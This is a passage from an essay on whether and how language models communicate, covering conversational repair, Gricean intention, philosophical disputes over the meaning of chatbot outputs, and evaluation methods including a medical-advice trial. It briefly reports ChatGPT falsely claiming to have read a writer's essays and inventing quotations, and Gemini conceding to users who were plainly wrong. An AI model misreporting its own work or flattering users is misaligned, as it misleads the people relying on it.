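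The recordings in Schegloff's article include all three. Marcia was explaining to her ex-husband Tony why their son was flying home instead of driving, and said the soft top of his car had been "ripped off". This could have meant torn, so she immediately added that somebody had helped themselves. Tony checked his understanding by saying "Stolen", and Marcia repeated the word to confirm it.

In the other recording, Annie, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters, asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He assumed she meant shelters and began pointing out places. This made sense as a reply to her question, so only Annie could tell that he had misunderstood. In the third turn she explained that she meant the roads. He said "Oh!", paused for eight seconds and then checked that she wanted to know about the closed ones.

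Schegloff describes this third turn as the last systematic opportunity in conversation to catch a misunderstanding. If Annie hadn't caught this one, she might have told the press that a list of closed shelters was a list of closed roads.

Repair corrects misunderstandings, but not necessarily falsehoods. The office worker who is wrongly told "Ten to four" will probably say "Thanks" and go on working. The colleague has given the right kind of answer and they have understood each other, but the worker will still miss the train. A smooth conversation is therefore good evidence that people have understood each other, but much weaker evidence that what they said is true.

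### How much understanding is enough

In conversation, speakers and hearers try to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. The psychologist Herbert Clark calls this "grounding". He argues that they don't need proof that they understand a remark in exactly the same way, which no reply could provide. In "Contributing to Discourse" (1989), Clark and Edward Schaefer list several ways a hearer can give evidence of understanding, including paying continued attention, saying "uh-huh", making a relevant reply, and repeating what the speaker said.

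The purpose of a conversation determines how much evidence of understanding people need. A nod is enough when a friend is describing a holiday, but someone taking down a phone number will often read it back. Similarly, an office worker who hears "ten past four" as "sometime after four" has understood well enough to know it's late for another coffee, but not to decide whether to run for the train.

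Grounding can also make a word right for two people and nobody else. In a 1986 experiment, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave pairs of people the same twelve abstract shapes. Six times, one person described the shapes so that the other, who couldn't see the first person's set, could arrange them in the same order. The describer used about 41 words per shape at first and about eight by the end. One pair began with a long description of a person ice skating with both arms out in front, and ended up calling the shape "the ice skater". Another pair might have called it something else, since no dictionary definition determines the shape's name. But once both partners had accepted a name, switching to a different one without warning would have been confusing.

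### Wrong words that work

A speaker who wants to be understood can sometimes succeed with the wrong word. Mrs Malaprop, in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. The philosopher Donald Davidson used her phrase as the title of a 1986 essay about how audiences understand such remarks.

In Davidson's explanation, a hearer comes to a conversation with a "prior theory", a set of expectations about what the speaker's words will mean. When Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs", the usual meaning makes no sense, so the hearer adopts a "passing theory", on which "epitaphs" temporarily means "epithets". Communication succeeds if the hearer's passing theory is the one the speaker intended, even if it applies to only one remark. Davidson concluded that sharing a set of rules in advance is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication,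 and that there is no such thing as a language as many philosophers and linguists have conceived it.

The example shows that people can communicate with words that break the usual rules, but it is weaker evidence that they could do without shared rules. Hearers can work out what Mrs Malaprop means because most of her words have their normal meanings, and because they know the word "epithets" and notice that "epitaphs" sounds like it. If she got every word wrong, they couldn't tell what she meant. "Epitaphs" remains a mistake even after everyone has understood it, since she would presumably be embarrassed to find out. For her word to become correct, other English speakers would have to take it up and rely on it, as they did with "pea".

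Sometimes saying something is enough to make it acceptable. David Lewis describes this in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), where he compares a conversation to a baseball game. In baseball, the score partly determines what the players may do next. A conversation also has a kind of score, which includes what everyone takes for granted and how precise they expect each other to be. If a batter walks to first base too early, he has broken the rules, and the score doesn't change to make the walk correct. In conversation, the score often does change to make a remark acceptable, which Lewis calls "accommodation".

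Suppose someone leaving a meeting says "I have to collect my sister" to people who didn't know the speaker had one. The remark takes for granted that the speaker has a sister, which the others haven't yet accepted. They could object, but normally they just accept it, and the remark is then fine. Checking the remark beforehand against what the group already accepted couldn't have shown that it would be fine.

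Standards of precision can shift in the same way. "It's four o'clock" is acceptable at three minutes past, as long as nobody needs to know the exact time. If someone replies that it's actually 4.03, the standard becomes stricter and the original remark looks wrong. Lewis thought it was easier to make the standard stricter than to relax it again.

Accommodation also has limits. Listeners would probably question "I have to feed my dragon" unless the speaker was playing with a child. And when everyone goes along with a remark, that changes only what they take for granted. If the person who left the meeting has no sister, the remark was false even if the others readily accepted it.

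## Whether communication requires an intention to communicate

If, in every conversation, a language model gave each possible reply as often as people do, and its replies were just as true, relevant and polite as theirs, a critic could still object that nobody meant anything by them. A recorded station announcement communicates in a broad sense, but the recording isn't trying to tell anyone anything. If communication in a stricter sense requires someone who is trying to communicate, choosing the right words isn't enough.

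### What a speaker has to intend

Grice gave this idea its classic form in "Meaning" (1957), eighteen years before he published his maxims. On his analysis, someone means something by an utterance only if they intend three things:

1. The hearer should come to believe something, or respond in some other way.
2. The hearer should recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. The hearer should believe it, or respond, partly because of recognising that intention.

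An intention with all three parts is a communicative intention. In one of Grice's examples, three rings of the bell on a bus meant that the bus was full. Suppose the driver can't see the seats. The conductor rings so that the driver will believe the bus is full, and the driver believes it because the conductor is obviously trying to tell him so.

Other cases show why the first clause isn't enough. A murderer who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the body wants the detective to believe that its owner did it, but the plan works only if the detective doesn't notice this intention. Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, openly wants her to believe that John is dead, but she can see that he is, whatever Herod intends.

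Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, adds a case with no intention at all. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre to warn people means something by it, but someone who blurts it out because of a nervous tic doesn't, even if everybody runs for the exits.

| Case | Wants the audience to believe something | Wants them to recognise this | Wants them to believe it partly for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
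| The conductor's three rings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The murderer's handkerchief | Yes | No | No |
| Herod's dish | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Fire!" as a tic | No | No | No |

A speaker can mean something different from what their words mean, as Mrs Malaprop did when she said "epitaphs" and meant "epithets". A critic of language models might therefore be claiming either that a model means nothing by its words, or that the words themselves mean nothing when a model produces them.

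### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), where they describe meaning as a relation between words and the communicative intentions people express with them. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, whom we can call Ann, in place of her friend.

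The octopus manages small talk well. When Ann describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it can praise the invention without being found out, because her friend used to praise her inventions. Then a bear attacks, and Ann asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help her. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

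The bear is no longer a good test, since a current chatbot will readily give advice about bears and sticks. Its training text contains far more about both than two islanders would ever telegraph. But the objection about intention applies even if the octopus gives good advice. If Ann's friend had once sent her a whole survival manual, the octopus might send the right instructions merely because they are the kind of message that comes next. The octopus does intend to pass for Ann's friend, but like the murderer's intention, this one succeeds only while Ann doesn't notice it.

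The octopus has no experience of bears and no wish to tell Ann how to fight one. The story doesn't separate the two, but a person can have one without the other. Someone who has only read about bears can sincerely try to help, and a zoologist who has handled hundreds might type the same advice just to test the cable. Giving a model cameras and a robot body could therefore address the lack of experience without answering the objection about intention.

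### Whether the words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that even the words a language model produces have no literal meaning. Their first premise is that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Their second is that language models don't have such intentions.

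Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. A speaker called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

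They then extend the point to every word, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which they are speaking. Speakers still can't mean whatever they like. Sita can't use that sentence to talk about a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they would understand. She doesn't need to think about her intentions, though. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

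Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even such unreflective intentions:

- A model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language.
- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.
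- The software draws tokens at random from options that may not mean the same thing, while Sita chooses among different ways to express one belief.

The first reason is true only of a word's starting vector. As the network processes a sentence, it mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" gets a different vector near "cave" than near "wicket". The third reason leaves out training on rewards, which doesn't teach a model to match existing text. The last reason is more serious. If a model's reply gives a shop's opening time as nine in one run and ten in another, it is hard to find a belief that both replies express. But a model answers many questions the same way nearly every time, and for those the random draw affects little except the wording.

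The second reason leads to the deepest disagreement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have exactly the same parameters and produce the same strings as one trained on English. So nothing inside the model could make its words English rather than words of the other language.

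On their view, a chatbot's reply is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that an English speaker wrote it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". They accept that people learn a great deal from chatbots in this way. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets the reply that bats can, will naturally take "bats" to mean the animals and form a true belief.

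### Words that nobody intended

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
- A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produces it has a communicative intention.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false even of people. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third because they think ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

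Their main evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false, not meaningless, and the contestant loses the point despite never intending to use the word "rats". In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. The nurse misjudged what the doctor meant, but the message did have a meaning.

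For Stone and Stojnić, a speaker's word is whichever one the brain's production system selected, and it has the meaning its history gave it. This also explains Sita's remark, because her production system selected the word for the animal. The quiz is the better test because the contestant's intention, unlike Sita's, doesn't match the selected word, and the meaning seems to depend on the word rather than the intention.

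They argue that a model selects words in a comparable way. "Racket" can mean a piece of sports equipment or a noise, and training pushes the word's vectors apart in the two kinds of context because this improves the model's predictions. When the model writes "racket", one of these patterns helps to produce the word, and the model learned that pattern from text by people who used the word in that sense. No such process produced the ant's trail. The model also doesn't have to follow the conventions of English on purpose, just as we count a chess program's output as a chess move although the program has no intention of obeying the rules.

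This gives Stone and Stojnić a reply to the imaginary community. Two models could be internally identical and still produce words of different languages, because their training texts came from different people. Someone who thinks meaning must be determined by what is inside the system will reject this, but they would have trouble explaining how anyone can talk about a historical figure after hearing only the name.

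Slips don't prove quite as much as Stone and Stojnić need. The contestant meant to speak English and to say something about cats, and the doctor meant the message for somebody. These cases show that a word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend, but not that it can have one when nobody intended anything. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, defends the more radical view that a language could flourish in a community whose members had no communicative intentions.

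Words whose meaning depends on context are a further difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They think only the speaker's intention can decide. Stone and Stojnić answer that rules of language settle more of these cases than people suppose. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Many people hear this as a mistake about Reagan, although the speaker obviously means Thatcher. The example is good evidence that the speaker's intention doesn't always determine how a pronoun is understood, but one sentence pattern is far from showing that rules settle the meaning of every "she", "that" and "tall".

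Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots have to treat the chatbots' words as meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading every word and then quoted lines she hadn't written. If its sentences meant nothing, they couldn't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the sentences are false on the meaning readers give them, so the practical difference is small. But Stone and Stojnić are right that calling words meaningful doesn't praise the system that produced them. They leave open whether a chatbot itself ever means what its sentences say.

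### Saying words without knowing what they mean

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. Green starts from Austin's division of speech into levels. In a "phatic" act, someone utters words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. A "locutionary" act also requires knowing what the words mean. In an "illocutionary" act, the speaker also takes on a commitment, for instance by asserting or promising something.

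Green's example is "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "The dog barks." A person who knows only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb can perform a phatic act by saying it. The sentence is still about a dog and can still be true, even though the speaker doesn't know what it means. If dust settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in how the dust fell.

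Language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether they can do more. He accepts that there may be no fact about which of two meanings a model's word has when nothing decides between them, as when "Aristotle" could refer to the philosopher or to Aristotle Onassis. Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion differently, arguing that a model's names refer because a chain of causes connects them to the people who bore those names. Green objects that this leaves out words such as "not" and "every", which don't name anything.

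This middle position seems the easiest to defend. It explains why we can check a chatbot's sentence against the facts, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what goes on inside the model. But it attributes no more to the model than to the person who recites Swahili, and nobody would say that person was telling us about a dog.

### Whether a model could mean something by its words

Stone and Stojnić doubt that today's chatbots have communicative intentions. Training a model to please raters doesn't aim at getting a particular message across, let alone at getting a user to believe something by recognising that the model intends them to.

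Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, finds it too convenient to dismiss the models on these grounds. Training them to follow instructions arguably gives them implicit goals, and the instructions themselves may do so too. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an unreflective intention is a connection between an inner representation and what the speaker does. The word "rabbit" that Claude planned for its rhyme fits part of this description, but it isn't yet an intention to tell anyone anything about rabbits.

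Piwek instead proposes testing whether the system cares how others judge what it says. In July 2024, Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-4o offered to recompute every time. Piwek thought that neither behaved like a speaker who cares about their contribution. These were informal trials of models that are now old, and a newer model might well defend a correct answer, though it's unclear what that would prove. A model can pass if caring just means defending good answers and withdrawing bad ones, but arithmetic won't reveal whether it cares in any further sense.

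Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't be cooperative in the sense of Grice's principle. The argument goes like this:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the other person, which means being disposed to give their goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly.
2. When people do something together and one of them shows this respect, the other owes it in return. Otherwise they are taking advantage.
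3. We owe chatbots no such respect. Walking away from a friend in mid-sentence calls for an apology, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is replying doesn't.
4. So chatbots don't have this respect for us, and can't be cooperative speakers.

Almotahari adds that making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge by cooperating, so models can't assert anything either. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game even though they know it isn't real.

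The browser tab example may have a simpler explanation, which is that closing the tab doesn't hurt or offend anyone, whereas a friend might feel slighted. Almotahari agrees that we owe respect only to someone who can suffer that kind of harm. But a system might give weight to another person's goals without being open to such harm. The argument also wouldn't show that models lack communicative intentions. A liar gives our goals no weight, yet he meets all three of Grice's clauses because he wants us to believe something by recognising that he is telling us so.

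The test may also be too demanding for people. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". The child communicates, but probably has no intentions about what an adult will recognise. People often ask "How's it going?" without meaning to produce any belief, and an official's "I now pronounce you" gets its force from the office, whatever the official privately intends. Grice himself didn't want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Some philosophers conclude that his picture of linguistic competence is untenable for people. They also conclude that once we drop it and compare people and models fairly, we have no good reason to deny that models have communicative intentions.

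A lower standard for people means a lower standard for models, but models still have to meet it. A two-year-old who asks for a cookie and gets a spoon will protest, reach for the jar and try again. We can tell from this behavior what the child was after, without relying on the word "want". To credit a model with an intention, we would need similar evidence that it was trying to communicate something and would try another way if the first one failed.

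Leighton thinks the verdict depends on which theory of meaning we use. Followers of Grice look for intentions, while other philosophers look for causal links to the world, a biological function, or a part in a social practice. Leighton advises asking what we need the answer for. Models already take part in the practice, since people rely on what they write, challenge it and get corrections, but models can't be held responsible for a claim as a person can. The advice is sensible for a traveller, who mostly needs the right platform number, and for a court, which needs to know who is answerable. But it doesn't make the theories equally good, because a theory that implies the quiz contestant said nothing false is wrong about people, whatever our reason for asking about chatbots.

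### Two experiments

Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, tried to measure what intention adds to a conversation by using a model as a speaker without intentions. They collected 179 comments and 4,045 human replies from Reddit forums about Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs, then had GPT-3.5 write 537 replies in the style of an active member of each forum.

Rosen and Dale estimated how much of the original comment's content one could recover from each reply by comparing the vector of each word in the comment with the closest word vector in the reply. A low score, in bits, means that the reply stays close to the comment. After adjusting for the forum, the length of the comment and a few other factors, they found that the model's replies scored 2.71 bits lower than people's. They interpret this difference, somewhat playfully, as the contribution of human intention.

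The result shows that GPT-3.5 stuck more closely than people did to what the other person had said. It can't show that intention made the difference, because the model and the people differed in many other ways. People replied only to comments that interested them, while the model had to answer every comment it was given. Post-training may have made the model's replies blander. Reply length could matter too, though Rosen and Dale don't list it as a factor. The model could write up to a paragraph, and a longer reply gives each word in the comment more chances of a close match. Above all, they assumed from the start that the model had no intentions, and the experiment would have given the same number if it had some.

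In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. They used Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Like Williamson's sentence about not knowing that it's raining, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but sounds absurd as an assertion, because the speaker vouches for a claim and then denies believing it.

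The researchers took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) and "but it isn't". They told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the first ending most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentence made little difference.

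They then changed the situation so that Robin had to read a line aloud from a worksheet and add a comment, which meant "The side gate is closed" was no longer Robin's own claim. The models accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" far more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning before answering and by 40 without. For the sentence ending "but that's okay", acceptance rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. So the models were responding to what Robin was doing with the words as well as to the words themselves.

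In the last part, each model played both sides of a conversation. As the speaker, it rated what Robin would say in 12 situations. As the listener, it rated which situation Robin was probably in, given what Robin had said. In one situation, the evidence showed that a statement was true but Robin believed the opposite. For example, Robin might have read the safety reports on a glass walkway and still be sure it will break. As speakers, most of the models had Robin say that the walkway wasn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet as listeners, when given that sentence, they accepted this situation as an explanation.

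Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Their written reasoning often relied on known rules about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

That conclusion may be too strong. A listener has to explain a strange sentence somehow, even one they wouldn't be willing to say. Someone who would never tell a stranger their salary can still guess why another person did. Zheng and colleagues gave this part only to models, so we don't know how well people's two sets of answers would match.

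The study's questions are also about Robin's beliefs, not the model's. The answers can show whether a model connects asserting something with believing it, which a system would need to know to form Grice's kind of intention deliberately. They can't show whether the model has such intentions. Most people have never heard of Moore's paradox but still mean what they say, and a philosophy textbook can contain a correct explanation of the paradox without having any intentions.

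## How to judge a language model as a communicator

A traveller who asks a chatbot which platform the Leeds train leaves from needs to catch that train, and we can check whether they do, whatever the chatbot intends. Researchers often measure something easier to score, such as how well a model predicts text, how closely its reply matches somebody else's, how much people like the reply, or how often they mistake the model for a person.

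### Perplexity

Perplexity treats the next token of an existing text as the correct one. It expresses a model's average surprisal as a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction. On the mushroom forum, the model that matched people's replies had an average loss of 1.76 bits (a perplexity of 3.4), while the overconfident model had an average loss of 3.34 bits (a perplexity of 10.1).

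Perplexity helps developers see whether pretraining is working, but a model's perplexity can rise while its replies get better. After reward training with β at 1, our model began 62 per cent of its replies with "Which", up from 10 per cent. Its perplexity on the forum would be about 6.7, nearly double what it was, because most people who replied on the forum didn't ask which mushroom it was.

There is no overall best perplexity score, because the score depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1 in 256, or 8 bits of surprisal. One model encodes the word as a single token, so its perplexity on the word is 256. The other splits it into "un" and "happy", so it averages 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16.

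Even for one model and one text, a perplexity score also depends on the prompt and means little without it. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write poems about animals, then measured the probability it gave to each token of the same poem after a different prompt. The probabilities changed by 0.010 on average when the new prompt was another request for a poem, and by 0.034 when it was a request to rate the poem. The gap was smaller with a wider range of prompts, but it appeared in all five models tested.

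### Overlap with reference replies

Another method is to write a good reply in advance and count how many of its words the model uses. One common score, F1, is

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference reply for our traveller is "It leaves from platform four". The reply "Number 4, over the footbridge" is correct and helpful, but it shares no words with the reference and scores 0. "It leaves from platform five" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8, although it would make the traveller miss the train. BLEU, which IBM researchers developed for machine translation, counts matching runs of words as well as single words, so a good reply in different words is even less likely to score well.

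Adding references helps a little. If "Number four, over the bridge" also counts as a reference, the helpful reply shares three words with it and its score rises to 0.6, but the wrong reply still scores 0.8. No list of references can cover every reasonable reply, and one wrong word can make a reply wrong even when all its other words are right.

Reference answers work better when a question has few right answers, such as a name or a date. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), ten language models averaged an F1 of 0.230 on questions that require combining several facts, without looking anything up. F1 gives partial credit for a partly matching answer, so this score doesn't mean they got 23 per cent of the questions right.

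### Votes and imitation tests

People can also simply choose the reply they prefer. Public leaderboards show a voter two anonymous replies to the same prompt and turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, model A should beat model B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes. The highest rating at any time therefore shows only that voters prefer one model to its current rivals. It doesn't show that any of the replies were good.

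Voting counts whichever reply the voter prefers as correct, which is reasonable for a birthday poem. Votes are less reliable when the voter can't tell whether a reply is right. The office worker who heard "Ten to four" from a colleague would have rated the answer highly at first, because they only found out it was wrong when the train left.

Alan Turing proposed a different kind of test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges often choose wrongly. Judges who guessed at random would be wrong half the time. One GPT model fooled judges 70 per cent of the time, so it seemed more human to them than the people did.

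Passing as human for a few minutes is a narrower skill than working something out with someone. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) cites further evidence that people struggle to recognise AI in conversation, but it also cites an experiment in which models and people had to reach agreement through debate, and the models behaved noticeably differently from the people.

An imitation test can also reward worse answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about thirty seconds before giving a total that is 100 too low. The delay and the error convincingly imitate a person doing sums, but they make the answer less useful to someone who wants the total. A chatbot also fails the test if it honestly says it is an AI.

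### What people did with medical advice

A more direct way to judge a communicator is to find out what the other person understands or can do afterwards. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, collecting data between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that might be causing each problem. Each participant then imagined having one of these problems, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

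The researchers randomly gave participants one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

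| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

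People who used a language model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

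Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

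The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants named 1.33, of which 39 per cent were right, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces one of the messages, which mentions a sudden headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency help, but the other person's chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, though everyone in the trial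 lived in the UK.

The gap between 95 and 34 per cent is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be right, and participants named few. The models working alone also received a complete written description, whereas participants had to decide what to pass on. But people seeking medical advice in real life have to decide that too.

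The scoring was otherwise sensible. The doctors' list works like a set of reference answers, which suits diagnosis much better than conversation because a condition has only a few names. The trial also didn't rely on whether people liked the advice or felt they had understood it.

Bean and colleagues also tried two much cheaper tests that didn't involve people, but neither would have revealed the problem. The first used medical exam questions. On some topics, a model got more than 80 per cent of them right while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded. In the second, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

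### Newer medical results

The models in the trial are now old, and current ones have much more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would benefit. A model that already named the right condition 95 per cent of the time had little to gain from more knowledge, but it needed to ask better questions and make the important suggestion stand out.

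Who is asking also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly divided 68 medical students into two groups and gave one group a language model. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the students without it did.

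Medical students know which details to mention and can judge a list of suggestions, which may explain why they benefited so much more than the public. But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a recent study by Ramaswamy and colleagues used written cases to test the advice given by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. It recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much of this kind of result comes from the model, since the test's format also affects the score. A written case also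 can't show whether a frightened person would have mentioned the crucial symptom.

Google has tested a chatbot that asks patients the questions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging because patients in the earlier trial often left things out. But the study took place at one hospital, was paid for by Google's parent company, and had no comparison group. Patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) were given a questionnaire about whether the chatbot was polite, listened and seemed trustworthy. Their answers may help Google improve the chatbot, but they can't show whether patients understood their condition better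 than they would have after talking to a nurse.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely put everything they want into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested how 15 models handle this. A simulated user gave the models tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, revealing one piece of the instruction per message.

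In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split across several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, and then has to abandon an answer it has already explained.

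The models averaged about 90 per cent when they got the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when it came in pieces. Scores fell even when the instruction was split across only two messages. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than when they got the whole instruction at once, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too soon and rely too heavily on their earlier wrong answers.

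Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied everything the model needed. But the simulated user mostly just gave the next piece of information, while a real user could also say "You've forgotten the melting". People repair many misunderstandings this way, so the effect might be smaller in real use. Given the results of the medical trial, it would be unwise to trust a simulated user to settle which is right.

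Language models still answered worse in 2026 when questions came in pieces. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the F1 score of the ten models fell from 0.230 to 0.190, a relative drop of 17 per cent. Letting the models search for documents improved their answers, but no search method removed the drop.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that a model's performance on maths problems partly recovered when researchers deleted its earlier replies from the conversation and kept only the user's messages. The earlier replies had often interfered with its later answers.

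*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back while information was missing and then to answer as they would have answered a single complete message. The paper concludes that training can largely close the gap, though its test sets had only about 100 instructions per task. If that is right, models learn in training to answer too soon, and they can also learn to wait, even though they write one token at a time.

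### Clarifying questions and false confidence

A model that lacks information can ask for it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, cite research in which language models did far less than people to check that they and their partner had understood each other, and tended to carry on as if they had. *When and What to Ask* (2026) addresses this with AskBench, which turns ordinary test questions into conversations where the model must ask for missing details or challenge a user's mistaken claim. Reinforcement learning based on a list of these requirements improved both the models' questions and their answers.

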